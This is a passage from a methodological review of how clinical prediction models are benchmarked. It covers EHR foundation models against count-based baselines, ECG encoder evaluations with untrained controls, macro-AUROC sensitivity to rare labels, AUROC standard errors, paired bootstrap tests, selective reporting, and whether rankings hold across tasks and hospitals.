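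Gao and colleagues report the better of the two classifiers for each task, which slightly inflates the results of the count-based models, though they did the same for CLMBR. A third approach, in which one language model summarised the record and another model classified the summary, did best on three of the eight tasks, and the count-based models did best on the other five.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, compared CLMBR with XGBoost on counts, using either 16 training examples or all of them. These are their AUROCs:

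| Task | Counts, 16 examples | CLMBR, 16 examples | Counts, all data | CLMBR, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | 0.530 | 0.598 | 0.830 | 0.857 |
| 25 conditions (MIMIC-IV) | 0.553 | 0.549 | 0.848 | 0.782 |
| Readmission within 30 days (EHRSHOT) | 0.679 | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.691 |
| Pancreatic cancer within a year (EHRSHOT) | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.781 | 0.706 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps when data are scarce and that simple counts can overtake it when data are plentiful. The table supports this only loosely. With all the data, each method scores higher on two tasks, although the counts lead by larger margins. On readmission, CLMBR did worse with the full training set than with 16 examples, which suggests that luck or poor settings can move these scores by several hundredths. CLMBR was also at a disadvantage on MIMIC-IV, because it was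 pretrained on Stanford's patients and the team had to translate Boston's codes for it.

The strongest evidence for pretraining comes from Columbia University. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, trained six foundation models on Columbia's records and again on MIMIC-IV. For each of 14 tasks, they compared the models with the best of four baselines. Each baseline used one of two ways of turning records into tables, followed by logistic regression or boosted trees. With up to 100,000 labelled examples, the foundation model MOTOR had the best average rank for AUROC on both datasets. It averaged 1.79 out of seven at Columbia, where the best baseline averaged 3.57, and 1.33 on MIMIC-IV, where the best baseline averaged 4.33. Choosing the best of four baselines for each task makes the comparison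 demanding, and most of the other foundation models did not beat that baseline at Columbia.

Language models have since raised the baseline again. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, a language model rewrote each EHRSHOT record as a structured summary for an ordinary classifier. With ten patients per class, the best version averaged 0.701 over 15 tasks, while CLMBR and boosted trees on counts averaged about 0.60. With all the training data, it averaged 0.772 and CLMBR 0.725. However, the counts followed EHRSHOT's recipe, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain against features like those of Gao and colleagues.

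Pretraining therefore helps, especially with few labels, but by less than comparisons with weak baselines suggest. With plenty of labels, which method performs better depends heavily on the foundation model and table of counts the researchers chose.

### Setting up the contest

**Every method should be tuned equally hard.** Studies commonly give each method the same number of tuning trials on the same validation data. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) allowed every baseline 30 trials on each dataset. Equal time limits are harder to interpret because slow models get through fewer settings. *TabBioMed* (2026) uses equal time limits but notes this problem and reports how many settings each model completed.

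Methods can be tuned with different numbers of settings if the searches are equally thorough. *Clin-JEPA* (2026) tried six settings for logistic regression, which has only one hyperparameter that matters much, and 20 for LightGBM, drawn at random from 5,184 combinations. It repeated the search for every task and never used the test data to choose settings. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) lists a single configuration for its boosted trees, with up to 10,000 trees of depth six. Readers can't tell whether a search would have narrowed the gap between the trees and the new model.

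**Baselines should include a strong tree-based model that uses the full record.** Baselines often get a small, hand-picked set of inputs while the new method uses everything. In Pollet and McDermott's comparison of twelve algorithms, boosted trees on millions of features ranked first, but boosted trees on the short list of features from Johnson and colleagues did much worse. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) shows how a baseline's inputs can change a claim. Two foundation models predicted cancer three years ahead better than XGBoost did one year ahead when XGBoost used only diagnoses. After the researchers added drugs, procedures and demographics to XGBoost's inputs, one foundation model only matched it. The other, MOTOR, still did better for many cancers.

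The baseline should also get laboratory values in a form it can use. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health* (2026) counts creatinine results in different percentile bands as different events, so that the tree-based baseline gets the same values as the new model. For predicting a laboratory result, the simplest baseline is the patient's previous result for the same test. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) cites work in which this baseline beat foundation models for health records and GPT-4o.

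**An untrained encoder helps show what pretraining added.** A pretrained encoder can do well because of its architecture, or because the classifier on top can make good use of any reasonably rich set of features. To separate these effects from pretraining, researchers can keep the same architecture with random weights and train the same linear probe on its output. Berger and colleagues recommend this for electrocardiograms. The control takes very little compute because it skips pretraining.

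**The comparison should include the score that staff already use.** A win over another neural network doesn't show whether a hospital should change what it does. The older score must run on the same patients as the new method, with data from the same period. In *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, Johnson and Mark tested their gradient boosting model at random moments during each stay, where it reached an AUROC of 0.920. For the comparison with published severity scores, they used data from the first 24 hours. Simple scores can win these comparisons. At Yale, the hand-calculated NEWS beat the Epic Deterioration Index, a result that a study of only machine-learning models would have missed.

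A comparison at a single training-set size can favour either the new method or the baseline, so evaluations should report results at several sizes. Jeanselme and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples from 100 to 100,000 and found that the best foundation model's lead over the best baseline often shrank as the number of labels grew. Evaluations should also repeat the draw for small samples, because a different ten patients can give a different winner. Steinberg and colleagues drew each sample ten times and reported the spread.

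Papers should also state how many positive cases each sample contains, since a model learns less about a disease from 1,000 patients with five cases than from 100 patients with 50. The count matters most for rare diseases, where researchers hope pretraining will help most because labels are scarce. At Columbia, the foundation models offered little gain for ischaemic stroke and a form of leukaemia, each of which affected fewer than 1 per cent of the patients. Jeanselme and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained too few cases for the models to learn to recognise these diseases.

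## Choosing the set of tasks and deciding whether a difference is real

The number of positive cases limits testing as well as training. If only three patients in a test set have a disease, a method's AUROC for that disease depends mostly on which three they happen to be. Researchers who compare representations usually test them on dozens of labels, some this rare. They must choose which labels to include, how to combine the scores and how large a gap counts as a real difference, and each choice can change which method comes first.

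Testing on many tasks is still better than testing on one. McDermott, Nestor and colleagues objected in *Distracted Multi-task Learning* that many papers claim a general representation of patients but report only single-task scores. On a broader set of tests, their own representations often helped prediction but did not sort patients into clusters.

### Three datasets that nearly everyone uses

The best-documented problem is in research on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Berger and colleagues surveyed 28 papers from 2019 to 2025 that proposed a reusable encoder for the standard 12-lead ECG. Of these, 25 tested their encoder on at least one of three public datasets (PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and CSN).

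The labels in all three mostly describe heart rhythms and the shape of the trace. An expert can assign them by looking at the recording, so the recording contains everything needed for the right answer. But an ECG also contains information that experts do not readily see, such as signs of a weakly pumping heart, which doctors normally confirm with an ultrasound scan.

The survey also found that 25 papers used macro-AUROC as their headline score. Ten gave no results for individual labels, and 12 (43 per cent) gave no confidence intervals for their main results. Eleven compared their encoder with an untrained one. The survey started with papers from machine-learning conferences and added the papers they cited, so it may describe cardiology journals less well.

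### Five trained encoders and an untrained one

Berger and colleagues then tested five published pretraining methods themselves. MERL, KED and D-BETA learn from ECGs paired with written reports, while CLOCS and HeartLang learn from the signal alone. All five encoders had trained on the same 800,035 ECGs from MIMIC-IV. They also tested a sixth encoder, a standard network with random, untrained weights. For every label, they trained a linear probe, using validation data to choose among 16 settings.

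The tests covered the three usual datasets and three less common settings. EchoNext contains 100,000 ECGs from Columbia University with labels for structural heart disease, such as leaking valves, taken from ultrasound scans. Two private collections from Massachusetts General Hospital supplied pressures measured by a catheter in the heart, and heart failure within a year of the ECG. These are the AUROCs with all the training labels, averaged over labels where a row has several:

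| Test (number of labels) | Untrained | CLOCS | HeartLang | KED | MERL | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, broad diagnoses (5) | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.893 |
| PTB-XL, detailed diagnoses (23) | 0.834 | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.899 |
| PTB-XL, waveform (19) | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| PTB-XL, rhythm (12) | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.959 | 0.903 | 0.968 |
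| CPSC2018 (9) | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.849 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.958 |
| CSN (48) | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.910 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| EchoNext, structural disease (12) | 0.773 | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Raised filling pressure (1) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Raised lung artery pressure (1) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Heart failure within a year (1) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

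On the six rows the field normally reports, MERL averages 0.892, well behind D-BETA at 0.918 and KED at 0.917. On the other four rows, MERL comes first or ties for first. The usual benchmarks would therefore mislead a researcher choosing an encoder to detect valve disease, though some of MERL's leads are small. On filling pressure, only HeartLang was significantly worse than MERL, so the test could not distinguish even the untrained encoder from the best one.

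The untrained encoder beat CLOCS on eight of the ten rows. It beat HeartLang or came within 0.01 of it on seven or eight, depending on how one counts the rounded scores, and it scored slightly higher than KED on structural disease. Random filters still turn a tracing into a long list of numbers that depend on its shape and timing, and a linear probe can find useful combinations of them. Berger and colleagues suspect that the clinically relevant signal is obvious enough to survive random filters.

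Pretraining still helped a lot on some tasks. With 1 per cent of the training labels, the untrained encoder scored at chance on heart rhythms (0.499), while D-BETA reached 0.834. On structural disease with 1 per cent of the labels, the untrained encoder had the highest score of all six (0.694), although KED, MERL and D-BETA were within the margin of error.

*MS-ECG-FM* (Lewis, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this contrast. The reports that accompany ECGs are mostly machine-written and list rhythms and waveform features, so training an encoder to match them does not reward it for learning anything else. The usual benchmark labels describe the same kinds of feature, so they favour encoders trained on reports and make those encoders look more general than they are.

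To test whether the first untrained network was a lucky choice, the team built 36 more, varying the sampling rate, filtering, normalisation and type of network. On the broad PTB-XL diagnoses, the convolutional networks averaged 0.87 and the vision transformers 0.76. So an untrained encoder is a strong baseline if it has a suitable architecture, and a group that used an untrained transformer as its baseline would make its pretraining look better than it is.

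The comparison is probably less fair to CLOCS than to the others. Its public code handled a single lead, so Berger and colleagues extended it to 12 leads and retrained it, trying three learning rates. They used released weights for the other four trained encoders. All the results come from linear probes, and fine-tuning might widen the gap between trained and untrained encoders.

### How an average lets a few patients decide

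Macro-AUROC gives every label the same weight, however many patients have it. The test set for the PTB-XL waveform labels has 322 ECGs with an abnormal QRS complex (the spike in each heartbeat), but only three with a non-specific ST elevation, three with a T-wave abnormality and one labelled with premature complexes. Because there are 19 labels, that one ECG determines about 5 per cent of the final score, as much as the 322 do.

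MERL leads KED on these 19 labels by 0.002. The rarest labels account for more than the whole lead:

| Label | Positive test cases | MERL | KED | Effect on MERL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific ST elevation | 3 | 0.92 | 0.59 | +0.017 |
| T-wave abnormality | 3 | 0.87 | 0.74 | +0.007 |
| Premature complexes | 1 | 0.76 | 0.97 | −0.011 |

Together they add 0.013 to MERL's lead, so without these seven positive cases KED would have been ahead. When Berger and colleagues removed all four labels with fewer than ten positive test cases, MERL fell from 0.853 to 0.847, KED rose from 0.851 to 0.862 and D-BETA rose from 0.845 to 0.855, moving MERL from first place to third. In an earlier version of the study, which compared three trained encoders, MERL led D-BETA by 0.835 to 0.829 before the removal and trailed it by 0.819 to 0.846 afterward.

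After the removal, KED's 95 per cent confidence interval (0.846 to 0.876) overlapped MERL's (0.833 to 0.860), so the result does not establish that KED is the best encoder for waveforms. Because the ranking reversed, a lead of 0.002 on this set of labels is no reason to prefer either method.

An average over datasets can also change with the weighting and the datasets included. Across the six usual rows of the table above, D-BETA leads KED by less than 0.002 when every row counts equally. It leads by 0.011 when every label counts equally, because 48 of the 116 labels come from CSN, its strongest dataset relative to KED. Without CSN, KED leads by 0.006. In the survey, 17 of the 28 papers did not use CSN, so the choice between these two methods could depend on which datasets a group had downloaded.

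*Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, comparing ways of cutting waveforms from bedside monitors in intensive care, operating rooms and emergency departments into pieces for a neural network to read. In intensive care, a method called SeFT had the highest average over eight tasks, 0.615 against 0.611 for a simpler method. Its advantage came from sepsis, where it led by 0.039, and the simpler method had the higher average over the other seven tasks. On the operating-room data, another change raised the AUROC by 0.115 on one task and lowered it by 0.118 on another, while the average moved by only 0.006.

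Some groups average ranks instead of scores. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025), another ECG benchmark, reports each model's mean rank over its tasks. Averaging ranks prevents one extreme AUROC from dominating, but it treats a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1. A rare label can still distort the mean rank, because a lucky result on three patients can move a method from last to first on that label.

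*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalyzed one existing benchmark study under every combination of a set of design and analysis choices. Almost every method could be presented as the best or the worst under at least one combination. The datasets and the performance measure mattered most, the rule for averaging mattered less, and rankings varied more when there were fewer datasets. Researchers sometimes call this the benchmark lottery. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) cites several studies in which modest changes to the tasks produced a different winner.

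### How much an AUROC can move by chance

The standard error of an AUROC measures how much the score would typically vary if researchers drew a new test set of the same size from the same population. Hanley and McNeil published an approximate formula for it in 1982, and *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) sets out the derivation. For a true AUROC of $A$, with $n_1$ patients who have the outcome and $n_0$ who do not, it is:

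$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random patients with the outcome both score higher than one random patient without it. $Q_2$ is the chance that one random patient with the outcome scores higher than two random patients without it. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

For an AUROC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711, while $A^2$ is 0.64. With 10 positive cases and 1,000 negative ones, the three terms on top are 0.16, 0.24 and 71.04. Dividing their sum by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.085. The same calculation for other numbers of positive cases, always with 1,000 negatives, gives:

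| Positive cases | Standard error | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.042 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

Almost all of the uncertainty in the upper rows comes from the small number of positive cases. With 10 positives, raising the negatives from 1,000 to 10,000 would leave the standard error at 0.084. A dataset can contain tens of thousands of ECGs and still have too few cases of a particular disease for a precise estimate. *Resolving power* (2023) plots the same formula and shows that, in a sample of fixed size, the standard error falls steeply as the outcome becomes more common.

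Pollet and McDermott use a simpler rule to decide whether a task is worth including. They estimate that the standard error is at most about $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the number of cases in the smaller group. This gives 0.041 for 150 cases and 0.079 for 40. The rule assumes the worst possible variance, so at 40 cases it gives nearly twice the figure from Hanley and McNeil's formula. Pollet and McDermott use it only to select tasks, and a cautious rule suits that purpose.

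### Comparing two models on the same patients

Many readers check whether two models differ by looking at whether their confidence intervals overlap, which is too strict because both models are normally tested on the same patients. If the test set happens to contain unusually difficult patients, both scores fall, but the gap between them may hardly change.

The standard error of the gap depends on the correlation $r$ between the two scores, meaning how closely they would rise and fall together from one test set to the next:

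$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Suppose one model scores 0.86 and the other 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.04. Their 95 per cent intervals, 0.78 to 0.94 and 0.72 to 0.88, overlap heavily. But if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap is 0.025 and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.01 to 0.11. That interval excludes zero, so the data favour the better-scoring model. The two models' intervals would stop overlapping only if the gap exceeded 0.16.

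A paired bootstrap gives this interval without an estimate of the correlation. The researcher draws patients at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. The researcher scores both models on this sample, records the gap between their scores and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95 per cent of the recorded gaps.

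For example, with three such samples, one model might score 0.84, 0.78 and 0.81, and the other 0.82, 0.75 and 0.80. Their ranges overlap, but the first model scores higher in every sample, by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01.

Berger and colleagues used the bootstrap for their intervals and a paired permutation test to decide whether a method differed from the best one. A permutation test repeatedly swaps the two models' predictions for randomly chosen patients and counts how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. Swapping would make little difference if the models were equally good. The DeLong test is a third option that uses a formula instead of resampling.

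The researcher should draw whole patients instead of individual recordings. In the heart failure task, 46,694 patients contributed 426,081 ECGs, about nine each. Drawing ECGs separately would treat nine tracings from one patient as nine independent pieces of evidence, which makes the interval too narrow. Lewis and colleagues draw patients. CSN came without patient identifiers, so researchers can't take this precaution with it, and Berger and colleagues couldn't make sure that each patient's recordings were all in the training data or all in the test data.

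The bootstrap also fails when there are hardly any positive cases. For the label with one positive ECG, the 95 per cent interval for MERL runs from 0.73 to 0.79, which looks more precise than the interval for many common diseases. Every usable bootstrap sample contains the same positive ECG, so the interval reflects only variation among the negative cases. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.27 for one positive case at an AUROC of 0.80.

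Bootstrapping the test set doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. To measure this, *BenchECG and xECG* trains each model five times with different random seeds and reports the spread. But a small spread between seeds is not evidence that the result would hold for other patients, so a claim about a method needs both the bootstrap and the repeated training runs.

### Superiority claims in medical imaging

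*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined how often published claims of superiority survive this kind of scrutiny. It covered all 221 papers on segmentation from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a leading venue for medical image analysis. Segmentation means outlining a structure such as a tumour. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the program's outline and an expert's, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

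Of the papers, 54.8 per cent reported no measure of variability, and one gave confidence intervals. Yet 83.3 per cent claimed to outperform the state of the art. To estimate how wide the missing intervals would have been, the team used results from an earlier competition to derive a formula for the spread of Dice scores from their average. They checked the formula on 56 other competitions and applied it to the 77 papers with enough information.

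The median interval for the best method was 0.03 wide, while the median gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01. In 64.9 per cent of the papers, the second-best method's score lay inside the best method's interval. This comparison does not show that those leads were due to chance, because it does not account for both methods segmenting the same images. Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not intend the comparison as a test of which method was better.

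*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 conference papers, 126 on image classification and 221 on segmentation. Only 13 per cent of the classification papers and 10 per cent of the segmentation papers had tested whether their results were statistically significant. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

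For each paper that gave enough detail, the team estimated the probability that the second-best method was actually at least as good as the best. This probability cannot exceed 50 per cent, because the reported results always favour the winner. It depends on the gap in their results, the number of test images and how much the two methods agree. Papers do not report this agreement, so the team estimated it from other models and datasets.

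| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough detail | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5 per cent | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30 per cent | 58% | 25% |
| Test images needed to support a gain of 0.01 | at least 4,000 | about 620 |

The 86 per cent is the share of papers whose evidence falls short of a conventional standard, and many of their claims may still be true. Segmentation papers did better even with fewer images because each image gives a detailed score based on thousands of pixels, while a classification is either right or wrong.

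The classification figures also depend on how often the two models are assumed to agree. The study's median estimate was that both models are right on 67 per cent of images. Two models that are 90 and 89 per cent accurate must both be right on at least 79 per cent of images, so the study used 79 per cent in such cases. But that is the lowest agreement possible, and it means the models never make a mistake on the same image.

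With 500 test images, a gain of 0.01 means five more images classified correctly. If the two models agree as little as possible, they disagree on 105 images, with the higher-scoring model right on 55 and the other on 50, and the probability of a false claim is about 31 per cent. If both are right on a more plausible 85 per cent of images, they disagree on 45, split 25 to 20, and the probability is about 23 per cent. It falls below 5 per cent only if they disagree on fewer than nine images. The 58 per cent figure may therefore be too high, but the 86 per cent figure depends much less on the assumed agreement. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with higher and lower agreement, and their conclusions held.

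### Reporting the tasks that went well

These calculations assume that a paper reports every comparison its authors made. Suppose a group compares a new method with an old one on 20 independent tasks, and the two methods are equally good. On each task, the gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. The new method has a 99 per cent chance of coming out ahead on at least five tasks. If the group reports only the five best results, the average reported gain will be about 0.036, although the true gain is zero.

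Significance tests on each task don't solve this problem. With the usual threshold, luck produces a significant win for the new method on one task in 40. The chance of at least one such win among 20 tasks is:

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40$$

Labels from the same patients are related, so the true chance is usually somewhat lower. But researchers can also choose among several metrics, training-set sizes and ways of averaging, which raises it again.

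*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared logistic regression with gradient boosting on 66 public datasets. Gradient boosting was better on average, but reporting only selected datasets could make logistic regression look better.

Researchers can report results selectively without being dishonest. They may drop a task because the data were messy or a reviewer wanted a shorter paper, and they find fault more easily with a task on which their own method did badly. The best protection is to publish the list of tasks, the metric and the averaging rule before running any experiments, and then to report every result.

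A group that claims wins on individual tasks should also correct for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which Berger and colleagues used, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a gap has to be about one and a half times as large to be significant. Choosing one main task in advance avoids the stricter threshold.

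### A protocol, and the objections to it

Berger and colleagues recommend the following for any benchmark with many labels:

- Treat the macro-average as a rough summary and report the AUROC and AUPRC for each label.
- Give bootstrapped confidence intervals.
- Use paired comparisons for any claim of improvement.
- Leave out labels with too few positive test cases.

For ECGs, they also want tests on structural disease and patient outcomes, and a comparison with an untrained encoder. They want the field to agree on a core set of important labels, which would make it harder to pick favourable ones.

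Their cut-off of ten positive cases removes only the worst labels. At ten cases the standard error is still 0.085, far larger than the gaps between most methods. A better approach is to decide what gap would matter and work out how many cases it takes to detect it. The table assumes an AUROC near 0.80, ten negative cases for every positive one and a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' scores. It gives the number of positive test cases needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap:

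| True gap in AUROC | Positive test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 90 |
| 0.02 | about 580 |
| 0.01 | about 2,300 |

If the two models ran on different patients, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 2,900 positive cases. *powerROC* (2025) presents a web tool for such calculations. Only two PTB-XL labels, normal ECG and normal heart rhythm, have at least 580 positive test cases. In the EchoNext test set, four of the 12 labels do, including the one for a weakly pumping heart.

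Dropping rare labels makes it impossible to tell whether pretraining helps with rare diseases. Researchers could instead pool positive cases from several hospitals, or report the rare labels separately and leave them out of the average. Either way, they should set the cut-off for rare labels before seeing the results, because changing it can change which model ranks first.

Some critics say that outcomes such as future heart failure make poor benchmarks because no method could predict them perfectly from an ECG. Berger and colleagues, who include such outcomes in their broader set of tasks, reply that many influential benchmarks have driven progress even though scores stayed far from perfect, and that a partial signal can be clinically useful. Both points are right, but such tasks can leave a smaller gap between the scores of good and poor methods. On filling pressure, the six encoders had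 scores ranging only from 0.68 to 0.74, and 1,015 test patients were too few to distinguish most of them.

The other objection is that many valuable outcomes exist only in private hospital data, so other researchers could not reproduce the results. Berger and colleagues respond that machine-learning competitions have long used hidden test sets. A hospital can run other groups' models on its own computers and publish how it chose the patients and labels. A hidden test set also makes it harder to tune a method to the test data. But the hospital has to pay for this service and keep it running. Berger and colleagues' own tests on pressures and heart failure also use data that other groups cannot simply download.

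Researchers can still show progress under the stricter rules. Lewis and colleagues adopted the untrained baseline, the minimum of ten positive cases and a paired bootstrap by patient. They trained an encoder on ECGs matched with ultrasound, X-ray and discharge reports as well as the usual ECG reports. Averaged over 98 labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.915 for the best earlier model and 0.836 for an untrained encoder with the same architecture. On structural heart disease, it scored 0.834, compared with 0.792 for the best earlier model and 0.761 for the untrained encoder.

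Lewis and colleagues also plot, for every possible AUROC, the share of labels on which each method does at least that well. This makes a few extreme labels less likely to decide the result. The plot doesn't show which diseases a method is bad at, so they also report results by type of disease. On rhythm disorders, which the field has tested most, their encoder was no better than the strongest earlier ones.

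## Checking whether a ranking holds on other tasks and in other hospitals

A paired test on enough patients can show that one method beats another on a benchmark's tasks, but not that it would also win on other tasks. This is a particular worry when researchers chose the tasks for convenience. For example, doctors don't need to know whether a patient will have another chloride test in the next six months. But a method that predicts chloride tests well may also predict kidney injury well. If so, a researcher who tested only on chloride would still have chosen the right method.

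### Twelve algorithms on random and clinical tasks

To check whether a ranking holds in another hospital, Pollet and McDermott rebuilt twelve algorithms behind a common interface and trained each one separately on MIMIC-IV and on NWICU, a database of 25,923 patients from Northwestern. About 90 per cent of NWICU's patients spent time in intensive care, compared with 18 per cent of MIMIC-IV's.

Each database had ten clinical tasks written by experts and ten random tasks generated by a program. The clinical tasks included predicting low sodium within 48 hours, circulatory failure within eight hours and death within 90 days of discharge. For each random task, the program picked an event code from the database and a length of time, and the model had to predict whether the event would occur within that time. One random task was to predict whether staff would place a 20-gauge intravenous catheter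 within a year. The program kept a task only if the test set had at least 150 positive and 150 negative cases, and it limited how many tasks came from one category of event.

AI coding agents rebuilt the algorithms, one agent for each, so no algorithm got the extra care that researchers usually give their own. Each rebuilt version had to find a signal that the team had planted in artificial data. The team did not consult the authors of the original models, so a low rank may reflect a flaw in the rebuilt version. McDermott, however, had helped to develop MEDS-Tab and MEDS-EIC-AR, the sources of the two algorithms that did best overall. These are the ranks by average AUROC, with 1 the best:

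| Algorithm | MIMIC-IV, random | MIMIC-IV, clinical | NWICU, random | NWICU, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-large (boosted trees, millions of features) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MEDS-EIC-AR (pretrained to predict the next event) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MOTOR, fine-tuned | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| MOTOR, linear probe | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| MEDS-EIC-AR without pretraining | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| RETAIN (neural network from 2016) | 6 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
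| DuETT (pretrained transformer) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| ICU-XGBoost (boosted trees, short list of features) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| MEDS-Tab-tiny (boosted trees, smaller version) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| TECO (transformer without pretraining) | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| MEDS-Tab-LR (logistic regression, millions of features) | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| BEHRT (pretrained transformer, mainly diagnoses) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

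To compare the rankings in two columns, Pollet and McDermott check, for every pair of algorithms, whether the same one has the higher average in both. Twelve algorithms make 66 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would agree on about 33 of them. On MIMIC-IV, the rankings on the random and clinical tasks agreed on 60 pairs, or 91 per cent. Three of the six disagreements involved RETAIN. Across all six comparisons between columns, agreement ranged from 76 to 92 per cent, each time significantly better than chance. A group that used only the random tasks to choose the best algorithm would have picked boosted trees on millions of features, which also came first on the clinical tasks in both databases.

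### Where the agreement is weaker

In the published averages, random and clinical tasks on NWICU gave the same order for only 50 of 66 pairs of algorithms (76 per cent). RETAIN beat ICU-XGBoost by 0.057 on the random tasks but lost to it by 0.044 on the clinical ones. A researcher who used the random tasks to choose between them would have picked the worse one for the clinical tasks.

The percentages are also higher because MEDS-Tab-large came first and BEHRT last in all four columns, so the 21 pairs that include either method always agree. Random and clinical tasks ranked 39 of the other 45 pairs (87 per cent) in the same order on MIMIC-IV and 29 (64 per cent) on NWICU. Researchers usually want to compare methods from the middle of such a table, since few new methods are as weak as BEHRT was here.

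Counting pairs also ignores the size of a lead. On the random MIMIC-IV tasks, MEDS-Tab-large and fine-tuned MOTOR had the same average to four decimal places, and MOTOR won seven of the ten tasks. On the clinical MIMIC-IV tasks, MOTOR lost all ten, by 0.03 on average. The measure counts this pair as an agreement, but a researcher would draw different conclusions from the two sets of results.

Results on single tasks varied more. Each set of ten tasks gives 660 comparisons, each between two algorithms on one task. On clinical tasks, 15.2 per cent of these comparisons on MIMIC-IV and 16.7 per cent on NWICU went against the set's overall ranking. On random tasks, the figures were 8.3 and 10.9 per cent.

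BEHRT is the most extreme example. Its AUROC averaged 0.60 on the clinical MIMIC-IV tasks but reached 0.907 for death within 90 days of discharge, where it came fifth of the twelve. Pollet and McDermott suggest that an algorithm like BEHRT, which reads mainly diagnoses, should do better over longer horizons. On the random tasks, its AUROC rose with the horizon on MIMIC-IV but not on NWICU. Timing could also explain the result. The task starts at discharge, and if the database dates a stay's diagnosis codes to that moment, BEHRT would have them for this task but not for predictions made early in a stay.

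Pollet and McDermott also divide the variation in AUROC into parts. For algorithm $m$ on task $t$:

$$A_{mt} = \mu + a_m + b_t + e_{mt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how much better or worse the algorithm does than average, and $b_t$ is how easy the task is. The remainder $e_{mt}$ is the interaction, which is large when an algorithm does unusually well or badly on a particular task. It accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation on clinical tasks and 8 to 9 per cent on random ones.

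Some of this difference may be noise. The team trained each algorithm once per task, so the interaction also includes chance errors. Clinical tasks also needed only 40 cases in the smaller group. On MIMIC-IV, circulatory failure had 45 positive test cases and ventilation had 69, while every random task had at least 233 cases in the smaller group.

A further test gives some evidence that particular clinical problems favour particular algorithms, but not enough to say which. Six clinical tasks, including low sodium and readmission, were in both databases. The two databases' rankings for the same task agreed on roughly 80 per cent of pairs of algorithms, compared with 72 per cent for mismatched tasks among the six, a statistically significant difference. But when Pollet and McDermott compared the matched tasks with all mismatched pairs of tasks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

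### What the experiment leaves open

Ad hoc tasks are usually clinically arbitrary, and the method's developers choose them, often after trying several. The random tasks in this experiment are also clinically arbitrary, but a program chose them by a fixed rule before anyone saw a result. The experiment therefore suggests that arbitrary tasks need not distort a ranking much, but it did not test whether tasks chosen by a method's developers distort it.

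The random tasks were also better designed than many tasks in published papers. The program sampled prediction times from patients' timelines instead of counting back from the outcome. Every algorithm ran on the same tasks, and the results were averages over ten of them, whereas a paper that tests only on death in intensive care reports results for one task.

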